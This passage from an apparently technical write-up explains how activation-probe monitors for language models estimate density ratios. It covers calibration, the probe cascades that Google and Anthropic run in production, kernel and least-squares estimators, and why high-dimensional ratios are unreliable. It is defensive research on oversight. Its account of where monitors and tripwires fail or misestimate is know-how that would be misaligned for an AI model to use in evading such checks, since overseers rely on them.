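More data reduces both the overconfidence and the influence of the penalty, but only very slowly when the two distributions are far apart. Rhodes and colleagues call this problem the density chasm.

Developers also change the loss on purpose. The probes in *Constitutional Classifiers++* score a conversation token by token, but each training label covers a whole conversation. If a harmful conversation and a harmless one start with the same words, ordinary logistic loss pushes the score on those words towards a probability of 0.5. That is correct for a density ratio, since the words are equally common in both samples, but Anthropic wanted a low score until something harmful appeared. It therefore gave more weight to the tokens the probe already scored as most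 harmful, and averaged scores over 16 tokens. Together, these changes stopped more attacks than either did alone, but the score no longer estimates the ratio between tokens from harmful and harmless conversations.

### Temperature scaling and isotonic regression

Developers can correct a classifier's probabilities using held-out labelled activations. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by one number, $T$, chosen to minimise the logistic loss on the held-out data. If every log-ratio is 1.5 times too large, $T=1.5$ corrects an estimated ratio of 529 to 65.4. When the samples differ in size, the developer should also fit an added constant, because dividing by $T$ also shrinks the part of the log-odds that comes from the sample sizes. Temperature scaling never changes the ranking of activations, and fitting one or two numbers takes little data. But it assumes that the same correction works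 at every value of the log-odds.

Isotonic regression does not make that assumption. It fits a non-decreasing step function in which each step is the share of comparison cases among held-out activations with neighbouring scores. This can correct overconfidence that is mild at low scores and severe at high ones. However, it needs far more data and does worst at the very high scores where a tripwire operates. Suppose the held-out data contain 10,000 harmless and 10,000 bad cases from the Gaussian example, and the highest harmless case is at $x=3.72$, roughly where one would expect it. About 4% of the bad cases lie above that point. Isotonic regression gives them all a probability of 1 and therefore an infinite ratio, but the true ratio is about 230 at that point and rises gradually beyond it.

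For a tripwire, temperature scaling is therefore usually safer than isotonic regression, although its estimates at extreme scores are extrapolations. Isotonic regression is more useful for scores in the middle of the range, for example when reviewing logs. If a probe also separates the held-out data perfectly, neither method can recover the ratio, because the best $T$ shrinks towards zero and isotonic regression returns only 0 and 1.

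Even a perfect repair corrects only the ratio for the score, which is the average of $r(x)$ over all reference activations with that score. In the example with two correlated coordinates, a probe that uses only the first gives a ratio of 1.65 to any activation whose first coordinate is 1. This is correct on average, but the true ratio is 4.0 if the second coordinate is 0 and 0.43 if it is 1. Good calibration can therefore hide large errors on particular kinds of activation. Shire and Kim cite a similar finding by Biswas on detectors of prompt injection, the planting of instructions in data that a model processes. The detectors were poorly calibrated on attacks even before the attacks changed, and an error measure pooled over all cases could hide this.

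### Probes in use at Google and Anthropic

Google and Anthropic have both used activation probes on user traffic without needing the value of the density ratio. Kramár and colleagues, whose results informed the probes in Gemini, chose their threshold by minimising an error that weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Their validation data contained one set of ordinary prompts and one set of attacks. In that case, the best possible rule flags a prompt when its attack-to-ordinary density ratio exceeds 10, so someone with correct ratios could set the threshold at 10. Kramár and colleagues instead tried thresholds on the validation data, which works for any score that ranks prompts well.

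They also tested a cascade that uses the probe's result when its score is very low or very high and sends the remaining prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone. In a separate comparison of cost and error, a cascade of the two beat Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of its cost, though the error bars were wide.

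Anthropic's system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which screens for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, has a similar structure. A linear probe scores every conversation and sends suspicious ones to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then adds 0.55 times the probe's log-odds to 0.45 times the classifier's. If the two scores were independent evidence, their log-ratios would be added without weights. Weights that sum to 1 average the scores instead, treating them as two estimates of the same quantity. In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5's live traffic from December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. The probe's threshold could be loose because its alarms led to a second check rather than a refusal.

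Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes the same two stages for cyber misuse, in which a probe screens all of Fable 5's traffic. On ExploitBench, a test of building working attacks on browser software, Fable 5's cyber safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns.

A production system may also run the language model with a different batch size or numerical precision than was used to collect the training activations. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) tested 768 probes across such configurations and found that, for a fixed prompt, the resulting numerical noise did not harm the probes.

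## Fitting the ratio directly

A classifier estimates a probability, from which we calculate the density ratio. Between 2007 and 2011, statisticians working mainly on covariate shift developed several methods that fit the ratio directly. These methods penalise errors differently, most of all at high ratios, which are the ones an alarm depends on.

To compare them on a small example, suppose activations can fall in only three cells, A, B and C. In ordinary use, 70% fall in A, 25% in B and 5% in C, so $q = (0.70, 0.25, 0.05)$. In the comparison sample, $p = (0.50, 0.30, 0.20)$. The true ratios $p/q$ are therefore 0.71, 1.20 and 4.00, and an alarm should flag activations in cell C. Unless stated otherwise, both samples match these shares exactly.

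### Kernel mean matching

Kernel mean matching, which Huang and colleagues published in 2007, gives every reference activation a weight, so that the weighted reference sample resembles the comparison sample. In the simplest version of the idea, which Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori (2011), in *Density-ratio matching under the Bregman divergence*, describe, the weights only have to reproduce the comparison sample's mean. But many different sets of weights can do that, and most of them are not the density ratio. Kernel mean matching removes the ambiguity by comparing similarities between activations, usually with the Gaussian kernel

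$$K(x,x') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The kernel is 1 for identical activations and close to 0 for distant ones, and its width $\sigma$ sets what counts as distant. Matching average similarities under this kernel amounts to matching all the moments of the two distributions (means, variances, correlations and so on), which only the true ratio does.

With $n_q$ reference activations $x_i$ and $n_p$ comparison activations $y_j$, the method chooses weights $w_i$ that minimise

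$$\frac{1}{2n_q}\sum_{i,i'} w_i w_{i'} K(x_i,x_{i'}) \;-\; \frac{1}{n_p}\sum_{i,j} w_i K(x_i,y_j),$$

subject to two limits. Every weight must lie between 0 and a cap $B$, and the average weight must be within $\varepsilon$ of 1. This is a convex quadratic program, so standard software finds the best solution.

In the three-cell example, let $K$ be 1 for two activations in the same cell and 0 otherwise, and give all activations in a cell $c$ the same weight $w_c$. Up to a constant and a scale factor, the objective is then $\tfrac12\sum_c (q_c w_c - p_c)^2$. Its minimum is at $w_c = p_c/q_c$, the true ratio. If the cap is 3 and the average weight must be exactly 1, the solution becomes (0.75, 1.30, 3.00). The cap lowers the weight of cell C, so the weights of A and B rise to keep the average at 1.

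The method scores only the activations it was fitted on, which is a serious drawback for monitoring. A new activation has no weight until someone adds it to the sample and solves the program again. An analyst can still use the method on a finished log by putting the logged traffic in the denominator. Each logged activation then receives a weight, and the strangest activations receive the lowest weights.

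The same drawback makes tuning hard. Cross-validation fits a method on part of the data and tests it on the rest, but this method gives no weights for the rest. Users commonly set $\sigma$ to the median distance between activations, a rule with little justification. Sugiyama and colleagues also give a version that can score new points because it fits a function instead of separate weights, but they still knew of no method for choosing the kernel width.

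### KLIEP

The Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure, or KLIEP, fits a function that can score any activation. Sugiyama and colleagues introduced it in their 2008 paper on covariate shift, with the model

$$\hat r(x) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{b} \alpha_\ell K(x, c_\ell), \qquad \alpha_\ell \ge 0.$$

Each term is a Gaussian bump around a centre $c_\ell$. The centres are comparison activations because the ratio tends to be high where these are common, and fitting a function takes more bumps where it is high than where it is close to zero.

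If $\hat r$ is a good estimate, then $\hat r(x)\,q(x)$ should be close to $p(x)$. KLIEP measures the gap by the KL divergence from $p$ to $\hat r q$, which equals $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ minus the average of $\log \hat r$ under $p$. Only the second part depends on the fit, so the method solves

$$\max_{\alpha \ge 0}\; \frac{1}{n_p}\sum_j \log \hat r(y_j) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{1}{n_q}\sum_i \hat r(x_i) = 1.$$

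The true ratio satisfies the constraint, because $\hat r q$ has to be a probability density. Without the constraint, one could raise the objective without limit by scaling up $\hat r$. The problem is convex, and a simple algorithm solves it by alternating between a step that raises the objective and a correction that restores the constraint. Many of the coefficients are usually zero in the solution, so the fitted function takes less computation to evaluate.

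If we replace the Gaussian bumps with one indicator function per cell, the task in the example is to maximise $\sum_c p_c \log\alpha_c$ subject to $\sum_c q_c\alpha_c = 1$. The solution is again $\alpha_c = p_c/q_c$, or (0.71, 1.20, 4.00). The maximum is 0.16 nats, the KL divergence between the two distributions.

To choose the kernel width $\sigma$, KLIEP splits the comparison sample into parts, fits on all but one along with the whole reference sample, and computes the average log-ratio on the part left out. Sugiyama and colleagues counted leaving the reference sample whole as an advantage, since the comparison sample is often the larger of the two in covariate shift. A monitor trained on known bad cases, however, usually has few comparison examples. With ten bad examples and five parts, each held-out average would be computed from two activations.

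KLIEP doesn't need kernels. *Density Ratio Estimation with Stein Displacement Fields* (2026) describes a log-linear version and notes how closely it resembles the Donsker–Varadhan formula for the KL divergence. With the activation itself as input, it maximises

$$\frac{1}{n_p}\sum_j w^\top y_j \;-\; \log\!\left(\frac{1}{n_q}\sum_i e^{w^\top x_i}\right).$$

The resulting log-ratio is $w^\top x$ plus a constant, so this is a linear probe fitted with a different loss. The second term averages exponentials, so a few reference activations can have a large effect on it. In the earlier Gaussian example (harmless mean 0, bad mean 2), the true ratio averages 1 over harmless activations, and the 2.3% of them above $x = 2$ contribute half of that average.

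### LSIF and uLSIF

Least-squares importance fitting, or LSIF, measures the error of the fit in the most familiar way. Kanamori, Hido and Sugiyama (2009), in *A Least-squares Approach to Direct Importance Estimation*, kept the kernel model and minimised the squared error averaged over the reference distribution. Although the true ratio is unknown, it drops out of the calculation, because $r(x)\,q(x) = p(x)$:

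$$\tfrac12\int (\hat r - r)^2 q\,dx \;=\; \tfrac12\int \hat r^2 q\,dx \;-\; \int \hat r\,p\,dx \;+\; \text{constant}.$$

Both remaining integrals are averages that the samples can supply. For the kernel model they give $\tfrac12\alpha^\top H\alpha - h^\top\alpha$, where

$$H_{\ell\ell'} = \frac{1}{n_q}\sum_i K(x_i,c_\ell)K(x_i,c_{\ell'}), \qquad h_\ell = \frac{1}{n_p}\sum_j K(y_j,c_\ell).$$

LSIF adds a penalty of $\lambda$ times the sum of the coefficients and requires every coefficient to be at least zero. An algorithm can trace the solution for every value of $\lambda$ in one pass, but Kanamori and colleagues found that rounding errors build up along the way and can make the results unreliable. Their practical version, unconstrained LSIF or uLSIF, drops the requirement that coefficients be non-negative and uses the ridge penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\alpha^\top\alpha$ instead. The solution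 is then a linear system,

$$\hat\alpha = (H + \lambda I)^{-1}h,$$

after which uLSIF sets any negative coefficient to zero. By default it uses 100 centres, or all the comparison activations if there are fewer, so the system has at most 100 equations however many entries an activation has. Tuning is cheap as well. Leave-one-out cross-validation would normally require a new fit for each activation left out, but here a formula gives the whole score for about the cost of one fit. The developer computes it over a grid of values for $\sigma$ and $\lambda$ and keeps the best pair.

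In the three-cell example, $H$ has the entries of $q$ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and $h = p$. Each coefficient is therefore

$$\hat\alpha_c = \frac{p_c}{q_c + \lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 0$ this is the true ratio. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the estimates are (0.63, 0.86, 1.33). The estimate for cell A falls by an eighth, and the estimate for cell C, which the alarm depends on, falls by two thirds. The penalty has the largest relative effect where $q_c$ is small, because it adds the same amount to every denominator. Rescaling the estimates to average 1 over the reference sample gives (0.87, 1.19, 1.86), but the estimate for cell C is still less than half the true value.

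The ranking has stayed correct so far, but the ridge penalty can also change it. Suppose a small part of cell C has a reference share of 0.001 and a comparison share of 0.02, so its true ratio is 20, and the developer gives that part its own indicator function. The ridge estimate is $0.02/0.101$, or about 0.20, so the most suspicious activations now get the lowest score.

Removing the penalty is also risky. Of 100 reference activations, five should fall in cell C on average, but three or eight would not be surprising. With a comparison share of 0.20, the unpenalised estimate would be 6.7 with three activations in the cell and 2.5 with eight. With none, it would have no finite value, while the ridge estimate would be 2.0. Cross-validation has to balance this risk against the error that the penalty causes. With plentiful data, it would reject $\lambda = 0.1$ in the example, because 91% of the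 squared error from this penalty comes from cell C, but it can't reliably identify an excessive penalty when the cell contains few reference activations.

The kernels in a Gaussian kernel model all fade to zero far from the data, so $\hat r(x)$ does too. With the reference sample in the denominator, an activation unlike anything in either sample therefore looks ordinary. Putting the reference sample in the numerator, as Kanamori and colleagues did in their outlier tests, avoids this because low values are then suspicious.

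### RuLSIF and the relative ratio

Squared error works badly when the ratio has no upper limit, as in the Gaussian example. The loss includes the average of $\hat r^2$ over reference activations, and for the true ratio, half of this average comes from activations above $x = 4$. Only about one in 32,000 reference activations lies there, so a sample of a few thousand will usually contain none and give a misleading estimate of the average.

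The theory has the same weakness. The 2008 convergence proofs for KLIEP assume that the ratio stays between two fixed positive numbers. In *Statistical analysis of kernel-based least-squares density-ratio estimation*, Kanamori, Suzuki and Sugiyama (2011) prove convergence for a kernel version of uLSIF without the lower bound. They still need the upper bound, which they note can fail for two Gaussians with different means or variances.

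Yamada, Suzuki and colleagues (2011), in *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison*, changed the target instead. Their method, relative uLSIF or RuLSIF, estimates

$$r_a(x) = \frac{p(x)}{a\,p(x) + (1-a)\,q(x)} = \frac{r(x)}{a\,r(x) + 1 - a}, \qquad 0 \le a < 1.$$

The denominator is at least $a\,p(x)$, so the relative ratio cannot exceed $1/a$. Setting $a = 0$ gives the ordinary ratio. The fitting procedure is the same as in uLSIF, except that $H$ is a weighted average over the two samples, with weight $a$ on the comparison sample and $1-a$ on the reference sample. Liu and colleagues used this bounded ratio in the change-point detector described earlier.

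With $a = 0.5$, the relative ratio is $2r/(1+r)$, which is twice the probability that a perfect classifier would give if trained on equal numbers of samples from each distribution. RuLSIF at that setting therefore estimates the same quantity as a balanced probe, up to the factor of 2, but uses squared error instead of logistic loss.

The table shows what the methods return in the three-cell example.

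| Method | Cell A | Cell B | Cell C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True ratio; also KLIEP and uLSIF without penalty | 0.71 | 1.20 | 4.00 |
| Kernel mean matching, cap 3, average weight 1 | 0.75 | 1.30 | 3.00 |
| LSIF, penalty 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 2.00 |
| uLSIF, ridge penalty 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 1.33 |
| RuLSIF, $a=0.5$, no penalty | 0.83 | 1.09 | 1.60 |
| RuLSIF, $a=0.5$, ridge penalty 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

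The RuLSIF rows are on a different scale from the others because they give the relative ratio $r_a$. The ordinary ratio is $r = (1-a)\,r_a/(1-a\,r_a)$. This conversion recovers 4.00 from the unpenalized estimate of 1.60, but gives 0.80 from the penalized estimate of 0.89.

The exact relative ratio ranks activations in the same order as the ordinary ratio, but it compresses the high values. In the Gaussian example, the cut-offs for false-positive rates of 1% and 0.1% are ratios of 14.2 and 65.4. At $a = 0.5$ they become 1.87 and 1.97, so an error of 0.1 in the estimate can change the false-positive rate tenfold. At $a = 0.05$ they are 8.6 and 15.5, which are much easier to tell apart, but the function being estimated ranges up to 20 instead of 2. A tripwire needs a small $a$ if the data allow an accurate enough estimate. A larger $a$ does less harm when comparing whole batches of activations,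 because that doesn't require distinguishing between high values.

### One family of losses

These methods and logistic regression all minimise the same kind of error. Take a convex function $\varphi$ and define

$$B_\varphi(r,\hat r) = \int q(x)\Big[\varphi(r) - \varphi(\hat r) - \varphi'(\hat r)\,(r - \hat r)\Big]dx .$$

This is a Bregman divergence. The bracket is the gap between $\varphi(r)$ and the value that a tangent line drawn at $\hat r$ predicts for it. Since a convex curve never falls below its tangents, the gap is never negative, and for a strictly convex $\varphi$ it is zero only when $\hat r = r$. Sugiyama and colleagues showed in 2011 that choosing $\varphi$ recovers the earlier methods one by one. As with squared error, $r q = p$ removes the unknown ratio, and what remains to be minimised is

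$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[\varphi'(\hat r)\,\hat r - \varphi(\hat r)\big] - \mathbb{E}_p\big[\varphi'(\hat r)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_q$ and $\mathbb{E}_p$ are averages over the reference and comparison distributions.

| Method | $\varphi(t)$ | Loss to minimise | Weight on absolute error at ratio $t$ | Weight on relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSIF, uLSIF | $(t-1)^2/2$ | $\tfrac12\mathbb{E}_q[\hat r^2] - \mathbb{E}_p[\hat r]$ | $1$ | $t^2$ |
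| KLIEP | $t\log t - t$ | $\mathbb{E}_q[\hat r] - \mathbb{E}_p[\log\hat r]$ | $1/t$ | $t$ |
| Logistic regression | $t\log t - (1+t)\log(1+t)$ | $\mathbb{E}_q[\log(1+\hat r)] + \mathbb{E}_p[\log(1+1/\hat r)]$ | $1/(t(1+t))$ | $t/(1+t)$ |

KLIEP's loss has no separate constraint here to make $\hat r$ average 1 over the reference distribution, because the first term makes one unnecessary. If $\hat r$ can be rescaled freely, the loss is lowest at the scale where that average is 1.

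Kernel mean matching is closely related to least squares. Kanamori, Suzuki and Sugiyama proved that its objective is half the squared length of the gradient of the least-squares loss, so it finds the minimum of that loss by driving the gradient to zero. Both methods have the same exact solution, but they weight errors differently. In the three-cell example, overestimating the ratio in cell C by 1 adds 0.025 to the least-squares loss but only 0.00125 to the kernel mean matching objective, which squares the cell's small share.

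The last two columns of the table show how much a small error adds to the loss where the true ratio is $t$. An absolute error of $\delta$ adds about $\tfrac12\varphi''(t)\,\delta^2$, multiplied by how common activations with that ratio are in the reference sample. In *Binary Losses for Density Ratio Estimation*, Zellinger (2024) used the weight $\varphi''$ to argue that the standard losses give too little weight to large ratios. Under logistic loss, for instance, an error of 0.5 is weighted about 2,200 times as heavily at a ratio of 1 as at a ratio of 65.4.

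But for an alarm, an error of 0.5 hardly matters at a ratio of 65.4. If someone multiplies the ratio by prior odds, a 10% error matters equally at any ratio. The weight on a relative error is $t^2\varphi''(t)$, so a 10% error at a ratio of 65.4 counts twice as much as one at a ratio of 1 under logistic loss, 65 times as much under KLIEP's, and about 4,300 times as much under least squares. These figures also have to be multiplied by the share of reference activations with such ratios, which is tiny.

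The same weights appear in *BSO* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which uses ratio matching to derive a family of losses for training language models to be both helpful and safe. As the model's ratio grows, the weight on a training example levels off with the logistic choice of $\varphi$, grows in proportion to the ratio with KLIEP's choice, and grows in proportion to its square with the least-squares choice.

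When the model can represent the true ratio and data are unlimited, none of this affects the answer. It matters when the model is too simple, as a probe's usually is. Suppose the estimates in the three-cell example must rise by equal steps from A to B to C. The true values of 0.71, 1.20 and 4.00 don't, so every loss has to compromise:

| Loss | Cell A (true 0.71) | Cell B (true 1.20) | Cell C (true 4.00) |
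|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.63 | 1.69 | 2.76 |
| KLIEP | 0.68 | 1.59 | 2.49 |
| Logistic | 0.70 | 1.52 | 2.35 |

Least squares gets closest in cell C and pays for it in the two common cells. Logistic loss does the opposite.

Zellinger designed losses whose weight $\varphi''$ rises with the ratio, for instance in proportion to it or exponentially. He tested them on choosing settings for 11 algorithms that adapt a neural network to new data, over 484 tasks involving text, images and body-worn sensors. One selection method reweights validation data by the estimated ratio, and with the new loss it produced more accurate networks on average in two of the three data collections. A second method, which combines several networks, improved on average in all three. This is encouraging, but the tests measured the networks' accuracy and didn't involve alarms.

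Putting more weight on high ratios also adds noise, because the fit then depends on the few reference activations found there. For example, the least-squares term was dominated by one harmless activation in 32,000, and a loss whose weight rises with the ratio would depend on even rarer ones. Logistic loss is the safer default for a monitor with a modest reference sample. Least squares and Zellinger's losses are worth considering when there are enough ordinary activations to cover the high-ratio region well, which is realistic for a developer who can record trusted traffic at will. Another loss in the family limits the influence of contaminated data, which a later section discusses.

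### The comparisons of 2008 to 2011

The original experiments are now mainly of historical interest, but they show how the methods behave under conditions that suit them. They predate large language models and used samples of a few hundred points. The data had tens of dimensions at most in the tests below where the dimension is given.

In 2008, Sugiyama and colleagues used estimated ratios to reweight training data on nine benchmark data sets, five for regression and four for classification, with 7 to 21 input variables. Each trial had 100 training and 500 test points, drawn so that the two sets differed in one variable. Relative to an error of 1.00 without reweighting, KLIEP averaged 0.95 over 100 trials, while logistic regression and the ratio of two density estimates both averaged 1.07. Kernel mean matching averaged 1.00, 0.98 and 1.20 at three kernel widths.

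Kanamori and colleagues repeated this test in 2009 with uLSIF included, and added outlier detection on the 12 data sets mentioned earlier. They averaged the outlier results over three levels of contamination. Computing times are multiples of the time uLSIF took on the same task.

| Method | Prediction error after reweighting | Time | Outlier AUROC | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of two density estimates | 1.07 | 0.82 | not tested | – |
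| Kernel mean matching, median width | 1.17 | 3.50 | 0.608 | 751 |
| Logistic regression with kernels | 1.07 | 3.27 | 0.530 | 5.35 |
| KLIEP | 0.94 | 2.23 | 0.685 | 11.7 |
| uLSIF | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.661 | 1.00 |

KLIEP was slightly more accurate than uLSIF on both tasks, but uLSIF was much faster. Neither detected outliers well enough to serve as a tripwire.

Logistic regression has done better elsewhere than it does in this table. In the 2008 test on shifted Gaussians with up to 20 dimensions, KLIEP estimated the ratio significantly better than logistic regression. Kanamori and colleagues reran the test a year later and added the penalty on large weights that logistic regression had lacked. It then matched the best methods, and uLSIF's only remaining advantage was that it ran about five times faster, including tuning. Much of KLIEP's earlier lead therefore came from comparing it with an unregularised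 classifier.

On some data sets, logistic regression ranked outliers as more ordinary than ordinary points, and the shape of the model may also be part of the reason. Far from every centre, the kernel sum approaches zero. In uLSIF, with the reference sample in the numerator, the sum is the ratio itself, so a remote point gets a ratio near zero and is marked as an outlier. In the logistic model, the sum is the classifier's log-odds, so a remote point gets roughly even odds. If the live set is much larger than the reference set, ordinary points have odds well below even, and remote points get the highest ratios. Adding a free constant to the model would remove this cause of reversed rankings.

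Yamada and colleagues tested RuLSIF on 100 ordinary points and 100 points of which about 5% were outliers, over 1,000 trials. In one dimension, the ordinary ratio ($a = 0$) did best, with an average AUROC of 0.933 against 0.896 for the bounded ratio ($a = 0.95$). In ten dimensions, where estimation is harder, the bounded ratio did slightly better, with 0.859 against 0.842, but this gain was small compared with the loss from adding dimensions.

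### Cost per input

A monitor has to score every token or prompt while the model runs. For an activation with 4,096 entries, a linear probe needs 4,096 multiplications and stores 4,097 numbers. A kernel model with uLSIF's default of 100 centres has to compute the activation's distance to each centre, which takes about 410,000 multiplications and 100 exponentials, and it stores all 100 centres. It therefore needs roughly 100 times as much computation and memory as the probe.

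Both amounts of computation are small compared with the language model's. A model with seven billion parameters does about seven billion multiplications per token, and the kernel model would add 0.006% to that at one layer. With 10,000 centres it would add 0.6%, and applying such a monitor at each of 30 layers would add about 18%. The choice between a kernel model and a probe therefore depends less on computation than on whether distances between activations with thousands of entries carry useful information. Developers who want KLIEP's loss without relying on distances can use its log-linear version, which takes the same amount of computation to run as any other linear probe.

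## Why high dimension makes the ratio hard to estimate

The comparisons from 2008 to 2011 used pairs of distributions that overlap heavily. Activations from bad and ordinary cases can lie much further apart. A classifier may then separate the two samples almost perfectly but estimate their ratio badly, a problem Rhodes and colleagues call the density chasm. This can occur in a single dimension, but it occurs easily in thousands of dimensions because many tiny differences between the distributions add up.

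### The density chasm in one dimension

Rhodes and colleagues drew 10,000 points from each of two normal distributions with mean 0. The comparison distribution $p$ had a standard deviation of $10^{-6}$ and the reference distribution $q$ a standard deviation of 1. The true log-ratio is

$$\log r(x) = \log 10^6 - w x^2, \qquad w \approx 5\times 10^{11}.$$

They fixed the constant at its true value and fitted only $w$, using logistic loss. The model therefore had the right form, and a grid search could find the minimum because there was only one parameter, but the estimate was still far from the true value.

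This happens because the reference sample has a gap around zero. Of 10,000 reference points, the one nearest to zero is typically about $1.25\times10^{-4}$ away, or 125 standard deviations of $p$. The data don't show how fast the ratio falls between the comparison points and that reference point. With the nearest point at that distance, the loss is lowest at $w \approx 1.8\times10^{9}$, less than 1% of the true value. At $x = 10^{-5}$, the fitted ratio is then about 835,000, while the true ratio is about $2\times10^{-16}$. Either ratio would normally classify all 20,000 points correctly.

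Multiplying the sample size by a constant factor only reduced the error by a constant amount. Rhodes and colleagues repeated the experiment with the KLIEP loss from the previous section and with squared error on the classifier's probability, and neither gave better results.

From their experiments, they place the trouble above roughly 20 nats of KL divergence. This is a rule of thumb, since the one-dimensional pair is only 13.3 nats apart. In another test they compared independent normal coordinates with coordinates that came in pairs with a correlation of 0.8. Each pair adds 0.51 nats. With 100,000 training samples, a single classifier became severely inaccurate beyond 20 nats, which corresponds to about 80 dimensions. (*Density Ratio Estimation with Stein Displacement Fields* lists several remedies, such as classifiers over intermediate distributions, which the next section covers.)

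### How many samples a given KL divergence requires

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, studied the easier problem of computing an average under $p$ by reweighting samples from $q$ when the ratio is already known. They proved that this takes about $e^{\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)}$ samples, with a margin in the exponent that depends on how much the log-ratio varies under $p$. That is about 7 samples at 2 nats, 600,000 at 13.3 nats and 485 million at 20 nats. With far fewer, the sample usually misses the rare reference points that carry most of the weight.

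Even certifying that two distributions are far apart is hard without knowing the ratio. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) shows that no method can use $N$ samples to guarantee a lower bound above $\ln N$ on the KL divergence unless it makes assumptions about the distributions. For a million samples, the limit is 13.8 nats.

The proof applies directly to monitoring. Suppose a developer has $N$ ordinary activations, none of which resembles a bad case. Even if one ordinary activation in $N$ looked exactly like a bad case, a sample of this size would miss all such activations with probability at least a quarter, so the developer cannot rule out that possibility from the data. The true reference density would then be at least $p/N$ everywhere, so no ratio could exceed $N$ and the KL divergence could not exceed $\ln N$. McAllester and Stratos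 showed that this limit holds even when $p$ is known exactly, and *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) restates it for the usual case where both distributions are known only from samples.

A related result concerns the precision of KL estimates. For estimators that maximise a lower bound on the divergence, *Alpha-divergence loss function for neural density ratio estimation* (2024) gives the large-sample limit

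$$N \cdot \mathrm{Var}\big(\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}\big) \;\ge\; e^{\mathrm{KL}} - 1 .$$

At 20 nats, a standard error of one nat would thus take about 485 million samples.

These results require exponentially many samples because they assume no knowledge of what the distributions look like. McAllester and Stratos mention that assumptions about the particular distributions can give better guarantees.

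### Nearly perfect ranking with poor ratio values

Consider activations with 4,096 entries that are independent and have variance 1 in both samples. Each entry has mean 0 in ordinary cases and 0.1 in bad ones. A shift of a tenth of a standard deviation is invisible in any single entry, but the KL divergence is

$$\tfrac12 \times 4096 \times 0.1^2 = 20.48 \text{ nats}.$$

The best score is the sum of the entries. Dividing this sum by 64 gives a score $s$ with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 0 for ordinary cases and 6.4 for bad ones. The AUROC of $s$ is 0.999997, and at a 0.1% false-positive rate it catches 99.95% of bad cases.

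The log-ratio is $6.4s - 20.48$. The cut-off for a 0.1% false-positive rate is at $s = 3.09$, where the ratio is only 0.5. A few thousand ordinary activations are enough to estimate this cut-off roughly. A typical bad case, at $s = 6.4$, has a ratio of about 780 million. Only one ordinary activation in 13 billion scores that high, so no realistic reference sample is large enough to distinguish a ratio of a million from a ratio of a billion there.

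KLIEP requires the estimated ratio to average 1 over the reference sample. The true ratio averages 1 over the whole reference distribution, but over a sample of 10,000 ordinary activations it typically averages about 0.01, because the rare activations with high ratios are missing from the sample. The constraint would therefore make an estimate with the correct shape about a hundred times too large.

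A developer who somehow knew that the entries were independent and normal with variance 1 would only have to estimate the two means, which would avoid the exponential dependence on dimension. The table shows the result of plugging estimated means into the correct formula.

| Examples of each kind | AUROC of the fitted score | Typical error in a single ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9955 | factor of 9,000 |
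| 1,000 | 0.99998 | factor of 18 |
| 10,000 | 0.999996 | factor of 2.5 |
| 100,000 | 0.999997 | factor of 1.3 |

Even under these ideal conditions, ranking activations by their density ratio takes far less data than estimating the ratio itself. The results in the last two rows also depend on activations being normally distributed far into the tail. If ordinary activations had slightly heavier tails, the estimated ratios for typical bad cases could be wrong by orders of magnitude, and held-out data would not reveal the error.

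A tripwire can therefore work well here while its ratio values are meaningless.

### Distances between activations

The kernel methods in the previous section use only the distances between activations. In the 4,096-dimension example, the squared distance between two ordinary activations averages 8,192, with a standard deviation of 181. Replacing one of them with a bad case adds only 41 on average, which is much smaller than the chance variation from the 4,096 entries.

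A monitor that flags activations far from the mean of ordinary activations would reach an AUROC of only 0.62 here, compared with 0.999997 for one that uses the sum of the entries. The sum does better because it adds up the small shifts along their shared direction, while the distance ignores direction and accumulates noise from every entry.

Choosing the width of a Gaussian kernel doesn't solve this. With the width set to the median distance, about 90.5, the kernel value for two ordinary activations averages 0.607, with a standard deviation of 0.007, and a bad case lowers it by about 0.0015. A sum of such kernels with non-negative coefficients hardly varies, so if it averages 1 over the reference sample, nearly every fitted ratio is within a few per cent of 1. With a width of 10, the kernel value is around $10^{-18}$ for any two distinct activations, so every new activation appears equally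 far from all the others.

The wide kernel also ranks activations poorly. With 100 bad cases as centres and equal coefficients, its AUROC is about 0.62, because activations vary in length by chance. If the developer first subtracts the ordinary mean and scales all activations to the same length, the AUROC rises to about 0.999, but the fitted ratios remain close to 1.

Real text shows a milder version of the same effect. *Trust the Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar et al., 2026) measured how far 10,000 safe texts lay from their mean in 1,024 dimensions. The texts concentrated in a thin shell around the mean, much as vectors with independent normal entries would. Plain distance from the mean separated 2,000 toxic texts from the safe ones with an AUROC of 0.733. Mahalanobis distance, which rescales each direction by the variance of the safe texts, reached 0.944. The vectors came from models built to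 represent whole texts, so these figures may not carry over to activations inside a chat model, but they support rescaling the activations before using any method that relies on distances.

### How fast estimates improve with more data

Statisticians describe the difficulty of a problem by how quickly the error can shrink as samples are added. Holzmann and Meister (2026), in *Local polynomial density ratio estimation*, give an estimator whose expected squared error at a point falls in proportion to

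$$n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)},$$

where $n$ is the size of the smaller sample, $d$ is the number of dimensions and $\beta$ measures smoothness (roughly, how many bounded derivatives the ratio has). No estimator has a better rate for all ratios of that smoothness. With $\beta = 2$, halving the squared error takes 2.4 times as much data in one dimension, 64 times as much in 20 dimensions, and $2^{1025}$ times as much in 4,096 dimensions.

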